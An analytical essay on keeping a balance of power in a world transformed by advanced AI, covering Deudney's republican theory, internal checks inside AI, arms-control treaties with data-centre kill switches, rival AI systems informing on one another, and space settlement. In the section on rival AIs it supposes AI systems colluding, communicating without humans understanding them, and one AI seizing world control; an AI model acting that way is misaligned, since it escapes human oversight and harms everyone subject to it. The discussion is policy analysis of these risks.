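If the world came under one authority, people could still divide power within it. The political scientist Daniel Deudney gives the fullest theory of how in *Bounding Power* (2007). He argues that people face two dangers, violence between rivals who have no authority above them and violence by an unrestrained ruler. Republics try to avoid both by binding the holders of power to one another, so that none can act alone on the most dangerous matters.

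Deudney's main example is the United States between 1787 and 1861. The states gave up the right to make war or treaties on their own, but they kept militias, courts and taxes. The federal army had only about 16,000 men in 1860. A president who wanted to crush a state needed the other states to send troops, and a state that wanted to leave had to face those troops. Deudney thinks nuclear weapons have since made the world's states as dangerous to one another as the thirteen colonies were, so states now need to bind one another through arms control. He does not want a world state strong enough to rule them.

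CWPS's *How an AGI will get control of the world* (2025), a post on a federalist blog, applies this tradition to AI. It predicts that the first AI to match people at nearly everything will take over the world, and proposes building checks and balances into that AI's reasoning. The precedent comes from James Madison, who followed David Hume in believing that a large union could contain many factions without letting any of them win. On this view, internal balances "replace the old external checks by warring powers".

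But Madison's factions were groups of people with their own property, voters and, in the case of the states, armed men. Congress could resist a president because its members wanted different things and did not depend on him for their seats. Parts of one AI that share the same training would not have that kind of independence. A developer could tell one part to criticise another, but the critic would be more like a company's audit department than a separate branch of government.

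Dividing government among people is a stronger proposal, but AI weakens it too, because a ruler with automated soldiers and officials needs fewer people who might refuse an order. Companies may be another check, at least for now. Segal notes that private investment in AI in the United States passed $109 billion in 2024, while Washington put about $3.3 billion into non-defence AI research in fiscal 2025. When Anthropic and the Pentagon quarrelled over using AI for surveillance and autonomous weapons, the Pentagon labelled the company a supply-chain risk while American forces were using its model in operations against Iran. The company could refuse some uses of its product and the government could punish it for refusing, so neither had full control. Nobody designed this arrangement, but it is roughly what Deudney would want.

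As a different internal check, Forethought proposes training the leader's AI to refuse to attack or subjugate other countries. The leader would give up little that it needs, since it could still grow as rich as it liked. But the check would bind the leader only if it could not retrain the AI, switch it off or build another. The leader would have to hand military power permanently to the AI, and other governments would have to verify that no group of people could ever take that power back. Forethought admits that this might look insane to Americans.

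Internal checks can partly replace the example set by foreign countries, if the parts of a union may govern themselves differently and people can move between them. They can also restrain a ruler before anyone needs rescuing. But if they fail in a closed world, no outside power can step in. The American union broke down in 1861, and the war that followed killed more than 600,000 people. Even then, outside powers existed, and the Confederacy spent much of the war hoping that Britain or France would come to its aid.

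### Agreements made before anyone dominates

Governments that do not know which of them will lead in ten years have a reason to sign a treaty limiting what any leading government can do. Once one of them is clearly ahead, it has much less reason to sign. Pimpale observes that arms control treaties have worked when both sides had something to give up.

The most detailed current plan is in *AI 2040*, a scenario that AI Futures Project offers as a recommendation. It describes how the American and Chinese governments could delay superintelligence from 2030, when AI Futures Project thinks it would otherwise arrive, to 2040. Planned Obsolescence's *Total research transparency would be nice* sums up this "Plan A" as an arms control deal that lets both countries take their time without fearing that the other will cut corners. The deal would forbid runaway progress in which AI rapidly improves AI.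 Developers would have to publish what they do in their research data centres, and several companies in several countries would reach similar levels of ability. If the deal collapsed, each side could destroy the chips that the other had added since the deal began, for example with switches built into the data centres.

The most relevant part of the plan is letting several countries keep pace with one another, because that would preserve something very like an outside power. The switches are cleverer but more dangerous, because a government that can destroy its rival's data centres in response to cheating can also do it as an opening attack, and so can a hacker who gains control of the switch. Enforcement is also difficult, since a country that can turn off the monitoring on its own soil can leave the agreement whenever it likes, while monitors too strong for any country to turn off would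 be the single power that the agreement was meant to prevent.

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence (2025)* sets out a complete draft treaty with a similar aim. Its drafters accept that the United States would give up its lead, that inspections might leak secrets, and that industry and financial markets would suffer, but they think racing ahead would be worse.

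Verification is the weak point of any such treaty. The Washington naval treaty of 1922 capped the battleship fleets of Britain, the United States and Japan, and held for more than a decade, partly because battleships are hard to hide. The Soviet biological weapons programme that Vladimir Pasechnik exposed broke a treaty that had no inspections. Large data centres are also hard to hide, since they need a lot of land and power, but an improvement in the software running inside them is easier to conceal, as laboratory work on germs is. The Astralis Foundation's *Middle Powers and Transformative AI* (2026) suggests that middle powers could supply neutral inspectors, and offers about $10 million for work on this and related ideas. Even a perfectly verified treaty lasts only while its members want it. Japan gave notice in 1934 that it would leave the naval treaty, and the limits ended two years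 later.

*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) makes a narrower proposal, for American laws governing the companies at the forefront of AI. Dario Amodei, who runs one of them, wants mandatory risk assessments, outside testing, government evaluators inside the companies, and a power to block risky training. He also suggests waiting perhaps 60 to 90 days before a much stronger model is allowed to help build the next one. If each generation took nine months, adding a 75-day wait would slow the pace of new generations by about a fifth.

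That delay would matter for the balance of power, though the proposal is mainly about safety. Chinese models trail American ones by roughly four to nine months, and a law that bound only American companies would let them catch up by two or three months with each generation. This is an advantage for anyone who wants an outside power to survive, but many American legislators will see it as a reason to vote no. Stanton (2026), in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*, reports that Democrats could push an AI bill through Congress after they take control of both houses in January, but that the White House may be unfriendly to it.

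Britain wants a wider agreement. According to the Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026), Andy Burnham called on all nations to accept that humans must always keep control of AI. He hopes to turn this into a "Manchester Compact" during Britain's presidency of the G20 in 2027, with commitments on human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial use. The plan is attractive mainly because the G20 includes both the United States and China, but its main weakness is that governments can endorse a principle without knowing how to carry it out. The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026) reports that Britain's AI Security Institute sees "significant limitations" in present safety methods and no reliable proof that they will work on stronger systems.

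Chatham House (2026) is more pessimistic about all such efforts. It considers coordination close to impossible while Washington and Beijing put national advantage first, and advises governments to prepare proposals for use after an AI crisis has changed their minds. Many arms agreements came about this way. The hotline between Washington and Moscow and the partial ban on nuclear tests both followed the Cuban missile crisis within a year. But a crisis that leaves one side dominant would remove that side's reason to negotiate.

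An agreement is meant to make rescue by an outside power unnecessary, and to slow events enough for other substitutes to be ready. It does not do any of the things an outside power used to do.

### AI systems with different makers and owners

People who cannot check a powerful AI themselves might have another AI check it. This resembles how competition authorities break up cartels. In 1993 the US Justice Department began guaranteeing immunity to the first company to confess to a cartel before an investigation started, and applications rose from about one a year to more than one a month. Several drug companies had been fixing the price of vitamins since about 1990. In 1999 one of them, Rhône-Poulenc, cooperated and escaped prosecution, while its partner Hoffmann-La Roche paid a $500 million fine.

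The scheme works because one informer is enough to expose a plot. Suppose five AI systems each have an independent 30 per cent chance of reporting a plot they have discovered. The chance that none of them reports it is 0.7⁵, or about 17 per cent. With ten systems it is under 3 per cent. As with hidden aims, shared training data would make it more likely that they all stay silent, so the systems need separate origins. They also need separate owners, because a company that owns both an AI and its inspector loses money when the inspector finds a fault.

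Rivalry protects people best when an AI gains by exposing another AI and people can confirm the report for themselves. Engineers can confirm a reported flaw in code by running the code and seeing it fail. A claim that a rival secretly intends harm is much harder to confirm, and an AI could invent one to damage a competitor.

The vitamin companies feared the courts, which could fine them and imprison their managers. AI systems would have less reason to inform on one another if together they were stronger than any authority that could reward or punish them. They might then do better by sharing control, as the powers that partitioned Poland did. Combining would also be easier if they could communicate without people understanding them, or if only two or three were left.

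CWPS rejects balancing rival AIs against each other. It expects them to infiltrate each other constantly, with the advantage shifting so fast that one would soon win, and the winner would be more ruthless for having fought. This applies Martin Wight's reasoning about repeated bids for sole rule to a faster contest. It is plausible for AIs that already run their own affairs, but less so for systems that companies still own and can switch off. If used early, AI systems of separate origin can provide the comparison that foreign countries once did. But they are not a reliable reserve of force, because nobody knows whose side they would take.

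### Settlement in space

Only space could still add new territory to the system. A self-sufficient settlement on Mars would be very hard to invade, and people could go there to live differently. It might even grow into a power able to come to Earth's aid, as the United States grew from European colonies. Space is therefore the only substitute that could restore all three of the old services.

Deudney thinks this hope is badly mistaken. In *Dark Skies* (2020), he points out that the most important use of rockets so far has been to carry nuclear warheads, so the move into space has already made people less safe. Any civilisation able to push an asteroid away from Earth could also push one toward it. Settlers would depend on sealed habitats for air and water, so whoever controlled the machinery would have great power over everyone else. After enough generations in different conditions, the inhabitants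 of separate worlds might become strangers, or even different species, with highly destructive weapons and no government over them. Deudney recommends putting off colonisation and using space for the benefit of Earth.

The point about asteroids is the hardest to answer because it applies even to well-meaning settlers. The point about tyranny is less certain. Ships at sea were also dangerous places where captains had great power, yet many of the colonies their passengers founded became freer than the countries they had left. Unlike settlers in space, however, those colonists arrived in places where they could breathe the air.

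A more immediate objection is that a space settlement would need supplies from Earth for decades, and whoever controlled the launch sites could stop them. A leader in AI would also probably settle space first and, as Davidson suggests, might claim most of the solar system.

### A leader two years from outweighing everyone

Suppose that in January 2027 a country with 40 per cent of the world's productive capacity gains a 20-point growth advantage, which would let it outweigh the rest of the world combined in about two years. Suppose too that the other countries can halve this advantage by cutting off its supply of chips and chip-making equipment, though the figure of half is a guess. Halving the advantage doubles the time left, so the earlier they begin, the more time they gain.

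| Months since January 2027 | Leader's share of world capacity | Delay gained if the cutoff starts then |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 40 per cent | 24 months |
| 6 | 42 per cent | 18 months |
| 12 | 45 per cent | 12 months |
| 18 | 47 per cent | 6 months |

The nuclear powers could act immediately, because their weapons already exist. When the leader passed 50 per cent, it would very probably still lack the satellites and interceptors needed to disarm Russia or China, because they take years to build. Brazil and Indonesia, which have no nuclear weapons, would remain exposed.

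Most new computing capacity would come too late. The first European gigafactories would open around month 18, and Japan's general model would appear between months 15 and 27. A coalition that launched Leicht's project at once might have a competitive model at about month 24, provided Nvidia was still allowed to sell it chips. The four countries at the centre of chip production could act much sooner if they agreed among themselves and could bear the leader's retaliation.

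The Manchester Compact might be ready for signature late in 2027, when the leader would have about 45 per cent. A full treaty with inspections would probably take longer. The talks that produced the first limits on American and Soviet missiles lasted two and a half years, even though the two sides were counting objects they could photograph from space. A short agreement to share models or pause the fastest research might be possible if the leader itself feared what it was building.

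Legislators, judges, engineers and soldiers in the leading country could move faster than any foreign coalition. The Moscow coup of 1991, for example, collapsed in three days. But they would also find it hardest to see their own country's success as a danger, and many would be getting rich from it. Institutions that had kept their manual skills or already installed a second AI from a different maker would have some protection from the first day, while those with neither could not recruit and train people in time. Efficient journeys to Mars are possible only about every 26 months, and the next opportunity after January 2027 comes around the end of 2028.

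The other countries might find it hardest to agree that anything was wrong. After the first year, the leader's share would have risen by less than five percentage points. Its government could call this a good year, and economists would still be revising the figures. If the others waited for a second year of data to settle the argument, the leader would already outweigh them.
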